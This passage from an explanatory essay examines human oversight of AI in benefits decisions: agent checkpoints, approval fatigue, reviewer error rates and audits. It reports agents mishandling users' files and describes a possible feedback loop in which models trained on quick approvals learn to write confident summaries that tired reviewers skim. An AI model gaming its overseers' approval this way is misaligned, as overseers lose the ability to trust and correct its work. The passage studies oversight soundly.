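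The law largely leaves the agency to decide how thorough its assessment should be. A useful assessment would include the actual prompt, the targets that the policy team considered and rejected, and the results of the tests with altered names. It would also call for new tests whenever the prompt or the model version changes. A poor one would list "a caseworker reviews all outputs" as the precaution against every risk. The agency writes the assessment and the GDPR doesn't require it to publish it, so a determined manager could leave out an awkward legal opinion, much as the Australian officials did. Even a good assessment doesn't mean that a person took part in deciding any particular claim, because the UK regulator doesn't count designing a system or entering data as involvement in the decision.

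### Claimants whom nobody foresaw

Nobody who makes these choices has seen the warehouse worker's file. Suppose she can sit for forty minutes on most days, but can't sit at all for three days after each spinal injection. The regulations may allow for conditions that come and go, but the model's template has only one box for minutes. If a caseworker points this out, the policy team can add a second box. But the next claimant may have two mild conditions that are disabling only in combination, and the team can't add a box for every possibility. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their fixed rules also can't handle cases that fall outside them.

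Tests on old claims have a similar gap because they include only the kinds of people who have already applied. Karvonen and Marks's results also suggest that a model can pass a simplified test and then behave differently once managers add the details of daily work.

The policy team can still decide in advance what happens to a claim that doesn't fit the template. It can tell the model to propose no outcome when the template's questions can't be answered from the evidence, and to send the file to a caseworker with a note of what didn't fit. This works only if the model recognises that a claim is unusual, which it may fail to do, and if someone has time to read those files.

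## What can a person do while the model is working?

A caseworker who steps in during a run can correct a mistake before the rest of the work depends on it. How much she can correct depends on whether she drafts with the model, approves its work at set points, or only watches it.

### Drafting, approving, watching

A caseworker drafting with the model might ask it to list the findings in the warehouse worker's file. She sees that the list includes nothing from a surgeon, tells the model to look again, and then asks for a paragraph on how long the worker can sit. The model does nothing between her messages. This is slow, but she knows the file by the time the draft is finished.

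Checkpoints suit an agent, an AI system that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. In about twenty steps, the agency's agent requests the worker's records from the hospital, loads them, assesses them against the rules and drafts the decision letter. It pauses for a caseworker at points the agency has chosen, such as after the records arrive.

A supervisor who is "on the loop" watches the agent work. The agent processes the day's forty claims without waiting for her, but she can stop it. The EU's AI Act requires this power for high-risk systems.

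In practice people combine these approaches. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents at work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned tasks with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the results. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so the findings largely reflect one company. Most of the evidence on agents also comes from programmers, who can run code to see if it works, while a caseworker has no such test for a refusal.

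### Twenty steps at 98 per cent

Suppose each of the agent's twenty steps is right 98 per cent of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. On an average day, about thirteen of the forty claims would contain at least one wrong step.

Suppose the agent loses page 61, which contains the surgeon's evidence, when it loads the file at step three. Every later step then lacks that evidence. A caseworker who sees the loaded documents after step five can compare them with the hospital's own list in a minute or two, and the agent repeats three steps. If she first looks after step twenty, she sees a fluent letter that doesn't mention a surgeon, and she may not notice the gap. If she does, the agent has to repeat eighteen steps.

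An early checkpoint can't replace a final one. Even if she corrects every error in the first five steps, the chance that the other fifteen are all correct is only 74 per cent, whereas a perfect final check would catch every error. The early checkpoint is more useful when an error is easy to see at the time and leaves no trace in the letter, as with the missing page.

Errors are rarely independent, since a badly scanned file may cause trouble at every step. In the extreme case, the agent fails at all twenty steps on 2 per cent of claims and at none on the rest. Each step is then right 98 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of claims are entirely right. With the same accuracy at each step, only 60 per cent of claims would be entirely right if no claim contained more than one error. The agency therefore has to count the claims that go wrong, because it can't work out that number from the accuracy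 of single steps. If the errors do cluster in bad scans, checking legibility at the start will prevent most of them.

One error may also cause the next. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time when every earlier step was correct, 67 per cent of claims will still come out right, but the faulty ones will contain longer chains of mistakes. Later steps can also repair earlier errors. For example, the family doctor's letter might mention an operation, which might prompt the agent to go back and look for the surgeon's report. If the agent repaired half its errors this way, about 82 per cent of claims would come out right.

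In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking an AI agent's work during a task saves time. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, people typically read the agent's history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. The researchers built a mathematical model of this routine and used it to place checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In a second study, 48 people finished tasks 13.54 per cent faster with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 39 preferred the checkpoints.

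The time saved is modest. The researchers were also considering agents that failed at many long tasks, and a more reliable agent would justify fewer stops. For the benefits agency, undetected errors matter more than time.

### What should the caseworker approve?

The agency can ask its caseworkers to approve the agent's plan for a claim, every action it takes, or only the actions that nobody can undo.

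| What she approves | Example | Requests a day | What can get past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | "Get hospital and doctor's records, compare them with the rule on sitting, draft a letter" | 40 | A step that fails although the plan was sound |
| Every action | "Open document 14 of 22" | 800 | Anything, once she has stopped reading the requests |
| Only actions that cannot be undone | "Send this letter" | About 80 | A gap in the evidence, which the agent could still have filled |

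A plan is short enough to read and shows her what the agent has misunderstood about the task. If it doesn't include the surgeon, she can add him before any work starts. But she hasn't seen the work, and an agent that planned to read the whole file may still miss a page. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do.

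If the reviewer has to approve every action, she could in principle stop any mistake. But at thirty seconds each, the 800 daily requests would take her nearly seven hours, not including time to read any of the files.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions protects claimants from some of the worst surprises. A letter to the warehouse worker's employer, for example, would reveal that she has applied for disability benefit, and the agency couldn't undo that. But mistakes build up in reversible steps. Nobody asks the caseworker about the missing page, because the agent could reload it at any time, and the refusal then comes up for approval looking complete.

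Designers can make fewer actions irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate ordinary software, recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and reversible deletions. The agency could hold letters in an outbox until five o'clock, so that staff can still cancel them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests sorting actions by risk, so that harmless ones go ahead, risky ones need approval and some remain forbidden. It also proposes that a request for approval preview what the action will change. A caseworker can judge "replace the surgeon's letter with a newer one and delete the old copy" but not "update record 4471". Later studies still need to test these proposals.

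A reviewer may also need to do more than approve or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of checkpoint in Amazon's tools for building agents. The first has the user confirm a proposed action, while the second returns control to the user, who can change the details or add information before the agent continues. A caseworker who knows that the worker changed hospitals last year needs the second kind to add that information.

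### How people answer an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions used this option in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

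Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Requiring approval for irreversible actions would have meant very few requests among the actions studied, but it would probably mean proportionally more at the benefits agency, because nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, and sending a customer an email counted as irreversible. An agency that writes to every claimant takes at least one such action per claim.

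Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

People who check every request could still approve 97 per cent of them, since most were probably harmless. An experiment in the same article is more informative because the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

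This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop examining them. As with the officials Spatola describes, the cause isn't necessarily carelessness, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the rare harmful request from the rest. Plans come up less often and give people more to disagree with, which may be why people reject a much larger share of them. Some people who reject a plan may only want a different approach.

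All these figures come from a company describing its own product. For the February report, Claude classified the actions and sometimes wrongly labelled them as involving a person, so the true share with a person involved may be lower than 73 per cent. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would. Those who got through fifty requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the automatic check would let 11 per cent of the commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's claim that its agent resists malicious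 instructions hidden in documents.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides some outside evidence on fatigue. It analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. We can't tell from accident reports how many accidents the requests prevented, but we can see why people turn the requests off.

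Showing the agent's reasoning doesn't solve this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, several participants said they skip the reasoning because there is too much of it. One felt that following the reasoning closely turned a person who should benefit from the AI into its maintainer.

### Why watching is hard

If constant requests wear people out, the agency could let the agent run and have the supervisor watch. The classic objection comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft where a computer does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder.

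Her best-known point is about vigilance. Citing earlier experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Rare faults therefore have to be detected by an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making people keep a log doesn't help much, since they can write down numbers without taking them in.

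People also lose skills they don't use. The first operators of automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that later operators wouldn't have that experience. The supervisor may have assessed claims for ten years before the agency began using the agent, but her successor may never have assessed one and won't know that a surgeon's letter usually matters more than a form.

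Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A person who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such time, and the plant is then behaving strangely and takes more skill than usual to run.

The handover problem is milder at the agency because a claim can wait, unlike an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If refusals normally run at twelve a day and reach twenty by lunchtime, software can halt the run, and the supervisor can spend the afternoon finding out why. Halting makes claimants wait longer for their money, so the agency shouldn't do it for every small change. Staying vigilant and keeping skills are no easier in an office than in a plant. To maintain skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part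 of each shift or practise on a simulator. She added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they so rarely have to step in.

Watching can still help over a short task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. They were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks. But they found supervising mentally tiring and were less aware of the tricks, because they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

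### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the way companies now design and use agents damages the abilities that oversight requires.

An agent's user has her own task to finish, and must also judge each step as an expert would, keep track of the plan and foresee side effects. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she takes shortcuts. She also does less of the underlying work herself, and becomes a poorer judge of it. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, quick approvals from tired users teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

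The paper recommends that developers build in some useful friction. The software could have a caseworker record her own view before it shows her the agent's, and group related actions so that she reviews them together. Ordinary programs could check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether the number of loaded pages matches the number received. Employers would provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and drop targets that reward volume. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The paper acknowledges that measuring reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results for performance ratings.

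One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Anthropic's usage figures give the objection some support, since experienced users interrupt the agent more. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each action to actively monitoring the agent.

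The interruptions are weak evidence either way, because they don't show how many errors users let through. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, about 32 per cent of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The tester experiment suggests that attention declines within a session, as Mitchell and colleagues would expect. Their claim that people lose skills over years is plausible for agents but less well supported, since it rests largely on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing and colonoscopy.

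### Fewer checkpoints, in better places

Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from having no such rules, but its critics, Mitchell and colleagues, also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In the model, each request uses some of that attention and makes a careless approval more likely, so referring more actions to a person can make a system less safe. The model's safest system refers fewer than all of its actions. Nobody has yet measured the best referral rate for real reviewers.

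People seem to prefer a narrower task to checking everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, with less than fifteen seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks.

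For the benefits agency, two fixed checkpoints per claim would be a reasonable start. At the first, after the records arrive, a caseworker sees which documents the agent loaded, how many pages each has, and which documents are mentioned in other letters but missing from the file. At the second, she decides the claim before the letter goes out. This makes 80 requests a day instead of 800. Between the checkpoints, the agent should stop and ask when two doctors disagree or the evidence doesn't fit the template. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

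With only two checkpoints, nobody watches the other eighteen steps, and the people who chose the checkpoints may have guessed wrong about where the agent fails. So the limits managers set beforehand still matter. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. If the benefits agent can't reach the payment system and can save letters only as drafts, a mistake at step eleven can still mislead a caseworker, but the agent can't stop anyone's payments.

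## How well do people catch errors in a finished output?

Suppose the agency's model proposes the wrong outcome in 5 per cent of its 10,000 claims a year, or 500 claims. Reviewers check every proposal before any letter goes out. They catch 60 per cent of the errors and miss the other 200. They also overturn 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct proposals, which adds 190 errors. The agency ends the year with 390 wrong decisions, 110 fewer than if it had adopted every proposal without review.

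If the same reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the errors, they miss 350 and still add 190, for a total of 540. After a year of paid review, the agency has made 40 more mistakes than the model would have made alone.

Whether review helps depends on two rates: the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. The model's own error rate determines how much each one counts. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of claims, and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors and overturn a share *w* of its correct outputs, review reduces the number of errors only when

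*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers wrongly override 2 per cent of the correct ones, they have to catch more than 38 per cent of the errors for review to reduce the total.

| Model's errors | Caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 2% | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 500 | 30% | 2% | 350 | 190 | 540 |
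| 500 | 60% | 4% | 200 | 380 | 580 |
| 100 | 60% | 2% | 40 | 198 | 238 |

In the last row, the agency has bought a better model, and review now more than doubles the number of errors. Even reviewers who caught all 100 errors would leave 198, because they would wrongly override 2% of the 9,900 correct proposals. As a model improves, reviewers need to override it less often to avoid adding more errors than they remove.

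The agency can't determine either rate from its override statistics. In the first row, reviewers override 490 proposals, 300 correctly and 190 incorrectly. A manager who knows that the model makes about 500 errors a year might see 490 overrides and conclude that the reviewers are catching nearly all the errors.

The sums also give every error the same weight. Changing a correct refusal to an award costs the agency money, but changing a correct award to a refusal leaves someone without an income. An agency might reasonably prefer 540 errors to 500 if far fewer of the 540 were wrongful refusals.

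### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Many experiments compare how people alone, AI alone and people working with AI perform the same task, which shows the net effect of the two rates. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

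People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, which matters to an agency that would otherwise go back to caseworkers without a model. But they did worse, by 0.23, than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. That comparison is useful to an agency that wants to know whether a reviewer adds anything to a model that could run by itself.

The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, such as award or refuse. In these tasks, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI alone. In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended, it scored 0.19 above. With only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with routine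 filling-in, which AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the system each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say. A caseworker who signs or overrides a proposed refusal is in that position, while drafting a summary together with the model is closer to a creation task.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was four points worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the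 AI. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. At the agency, a skilled caseworker would then catch more errors and spoil fewer correct proposals.

Wilson and colleagues infer from this pattern that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That goes further than the evidence, because reviewers who make a strong AI's results worse can still do better with it than with a weaker AI. The agency's better model leaves 238 errors after harmful review, still fewer than 390. In the 2024 analysis, people also improved most over working alone when the AI was better than they were.

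Most of those experiments predate the spread of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each step. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed work, so it probably omits the newest models.

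### Professionals who were told that the system discriminated

Lawmakers often want human reviewers to stop a system from discriminating, and average accuracy is a poor measure of whether they do. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested reviewers' effect on discrimination in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw twelve pairs of these people, described by age, gender, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

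One group chose without help. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally readily. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men. The warning didn't stop them from adopting the system's preferences.

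But they didn't follow the AI especially closely either. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Judging by their experiment, though, the same group of reviewers can have both problems, rejecting a great deal of useful advice while still letting bad advice shift their choices. Such a group would score poorly on both of the agency's rates.

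In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals explained their choices. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. The EU Policy Lab, a European Commission team involved in the research, recommends in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that decision-makers receive such guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases.

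### Recruiters who could look further

The professionals in that experiment could only choose between two people. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, have more options. For each vacancy, a recommender system shows them 100 candidates. They can look through this list or skip it, and then search a database of over 180,000 CVs themselves. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender.

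In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 of these vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided women's chance of being selected by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The system's top candidates, if recruiters had contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
| Those whom recruiters picked from the system's list | 0.79 |
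| Those whom recruiters found after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| All those contacted by recruiters who had looked at the list | 0.85 |
| Those whom the same recruiters found in their own later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who reviewed the list corrected part of its imbalance, and the candidates they later found through their own searches were the most balanced group. Kaya and Bogers also found that, among recruiters who looked at the list, the CVs they clicked on were more balanced than those they only saw, and the people they contacted were more balanced still.

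This is more encouraging than the Italian and German experiment, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they looked may have differed from the others from the start. Kaya and Bogers call the advantage of looking at the list statistically significant, but the 0.063 gap they give compares the later searches with the vacancies where recruiters skipped the list. The overall averages differ by only 0.041. A balanced shortlist also isn't necessarily a correct one, although candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the list was more balanced.

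The result may have been better partly because the Danish recruiters could find people the system had left out. The northern agency's reviewer can do something similar when she opens the file and finds the surgeon's letter on page 61. The southern reviewer, with his list of names and outcomes, is closer to the professionals who had only grades and a few personal details to work from.

### Forty-eight doctors and a failing system

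The systems in those two studies behaved the same way throughout. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, used a system that got worse while people were using it. According to *A human in the loop is not a control*, by the technology writer Neely (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent.

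If both sets of percentages refer to the same recordings, the physicians started out less accurate than the system they were checking. By the end, they were correcting more than half of the cases from a system that was always wrong. This fits the agency's arithmetic, in which the same reviewers can make a good model's results worse and greatly improve a bad model's. An agency that keeps reviewers for a model that rarely errs may in effect be accepting some extra mistakes in ordinary weeks in return for protection in case the model starts to fail.

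In the last block, the physicians caught around 58 per cent of the errors, close to the rate of the agency's better reviewers. But every answer was wrong, and the researchers had deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. A caseworker who sees one wrong proposal in twenty has much less reason to be suspicious and may well catch a smaller share of the errors.

Only six of the 48 physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Many must have rejected one answer after another without concluding that the system was faulty. A hospital that relied on them to report the fault might never have heard of it, but could have seen it in its records. On the figures above, the physicians departed from the system's answers in at most 29 per cent of cases at the start and at least 58 per cent at the end. The agency could monitor its own override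 rate in the same way, because a sudden rise is worth investigating even if no caseworker has complained.

The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and most real systems don't fail so abruptly. Neely doubts that a claims assessor who approves fifty outputs a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That is a reasonable guess, though the assessor can at least consult a file if her employer allows time for it.

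### Deciding before seeing the answer

One group in the trial had to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a task design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Judging first didn't improve performance. In the final block, the group that judged first was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's judgement first.

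Earlier evidence was more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people recruited online chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from these designs, and people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

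The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies measured different outcomes. Buçinca and her co-authors measured whether people copied wrong advice less often than those who received ordinary explanations. The heart-sound trial compared diagnostic accuracy as the system failed. It also split only 48 physicians into groups, so much of the 13-point gap could be due to chance. Neely gives no margin of error for the gap.

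The tasks also differ. A first judgement only helps if it is reasonably good, and most people know more about food than a trainee doctor may know about a faint murmur. A trainee who was unsure of her first answer may have abandoned it when the machine's confident answer contradicted it. When the sound and picture didn't match, her first answer may have been little better than a guess.

People can also hold on to a first answer too firmly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review of the field, describes physicians who frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Cognitive forcing could make this worse and increase wrongful overrides. But this tendency can't explain the final block of the trial, because holding on to a first impression should have helped when the system was always wrong.

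For the benefits agency, judging first and reading the evidence first are different safeguards. The physicians who judged first had the same recordings as the others but had to commit themselves earlier. A caseworker who reads the medical letters before the model's summary gets information that the summary may lack. The trial is a reason to doubt that a box marked "your view" will improve decisions by itself, especially if the caseworker fills it in from the summary, but it is not a reason to stop her from reading the evidence, including page 61.

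### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers have put much more effort into explaining a system's suggestions than into changing when people see them. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. They suggested that researchers spend less time on both.

The 2026 update gives a more favourable picture of explanations. People improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, because the studies with explanations also differed in other ways and they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They don't report a similar link between explanations and outperforming the better of the person and the AI. Language models may simply give more useful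 explanations than the earlier systems, many of which showed weights or charts. The professionals in the Italian and German experiment saw how each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade, but they followed the discriminatory system just as readily.

An explanation can help a caseworker who has something to compare it with. "The evidence does not show that she is unable to sit for long" is a clear reason for refusing the warehouse worker. A caseworker who has read the surgeon's letter will see at once that it is wrong, but one who hasn't will find the refusal more convincing because of it.

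If a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 proposals it marks as 90 per cent certain should be right, and a caseworker could spend most of her time on the proposals with low scores. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still give high scores to wrong proposals about a particular group. The mistaken ten-minute limit in its instruction doesn't lower the model's confidence when a claimant can sit for twenty minutes. The proposal to refuse that claimant may get one of the highest scores of the day, and so the least attention from the caseworker.

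Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than adding information to the screen. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better relative to both people alone and the better of the two when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this too is only an association. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

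### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

None of these methods measures how good the agency's own reviewers are. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, points out that keeping a human in the loop relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers, which they aren't always. Neely proposes adding known errors to the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues also raised this idea, but warned about workplace surveillance.

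At the benefits agency, a manager could take 50 closed claims for which experienced caseworkers have established the right answer, attach a wrong proposal to each, and mix them into the queue over a few months. The manager would have to make sure none of these claims produced a real letter. If reviewers catch 30, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 46 and 74 per cent. That whole range is above the 38 per cent they need if they wrongly overturn 2 per cent of correct proposals.

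To find the second rate, the agency can have someone else read the files for real overrides. At 45 minutes each, 490 files would take one experienced caseworker ten or eleven weeks. She would find the 190 proposals that the reviewers wrongly overrode, and the agency could count and correct those decisions.

A test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers who catch every missing page may still approve every refusal based on the wrong number of minutes. They may also recognise a planted error because it is cruder than the model's real ones. It would be sensible to plant copies of errors found through appeals.

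Neely concludes that an organisation doesn't have a human in the loop if it can't show that its reviewers catch errors. Strictly speaking, it does have one, but it has no evidence that this person improves its decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite Green, who warned that human oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. An agency would find that harder to do if it measured both rates and published them.

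### Who appeals?

After a decision has taken effect, the usual check is an appeal. For example, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the traditional public scheme, often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2024 patients and doctors appealed just under 12 per cent of denied requests. Insurers partly or fully overturned just over 80 per cent of the appealed denials.

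Out of every 100 denials, about twelve were appealed, and nine or ten of those appeals succeeded. The other 88 denials were not reviewed again. The share of them that were wrong may be lower than the 80 per cent overturned on appeal, because people with a strong case and a helpful doctor are probably more likely to appeal. But even if only one in ten of the 88 was wrong, about nine patients missed out on care they should have had, nearly as many as the appeals helped.

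KFF counted denials whether software or a person made them, so its figures can't be used to measure how often an AI system is wrong. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had, since the doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal.

The warehouse worker can only appeal effectively if she knows what went wrong. If the agency writes that "the medical evidence does not meet the threshold", she has nothing to challenge, and she may assume that the agency read her surgeon's letter and disagreed with it. If the refusal listed the documents the agency had considered, she could see in a minute that the surgeon's was missing. The list would take the agency little effort to produce, because the software already records which documents it loaded.

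The person hearing an appeal needs the original file. If she instead receives the model's summary and the first caseworker's refusal, she is missing the same evidence the caseworker was, and both documents give her a reason to agree with the refusal. The same applies where the law gives a claimant a right to human intervention after an automated decision.

Appeals also give the agency a biased sample of its mistakes. Hardly anyone appeals against an award they shouldn't have received, and claimants who are too ill to fill in another form don't appeal either. If managers judge the model by successful appeals alone, they can't tell whether a fall in the number means that the model has improved or that a longer form has deterred people from appealing.

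### What an audit finds, and when

An audit doesn't depend on the claimant, because the agency chooses the files. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the legal scholar Price's proposal to rely more on audits in medicine. Price wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and then have experts spot-check it or audit random samples once it is in use.

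The audit sample should include files in which nobody noticed a problem. With the agency's better reviewers, 9,510 proposals go through unchanged each year, and 200 of them are wrong. An auditor who rereads 500 of these files at random will find ten or eleven errors in about eleven weeks. About 190 wrong decisions will remain uncorrected, so an audit is a slow and expensive way to correct individual decisions.

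An audit is much better at finding patterns. If six of the ten errors concern people who can sit for between ten and thirty minutes, the auditor has probably found the mistake in the instruction, and the agency can search its records for everyone else in that range. A reviewer who saw those six claims months apart would have been unlikely to connect them.

Discrimination often shows up only when many decisions are analysed together. In the Italian and German experiment, each professional made twelve choices, any one of which could have had an innocent explanation. Gaudeul and colleagues found the bias by analysing nearly 17,000 choices together. But an auditor needs to know which group people belong to. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Kaya and Bogers later had to infer many candidates' gender from their first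 names before they could measure any imbalance.

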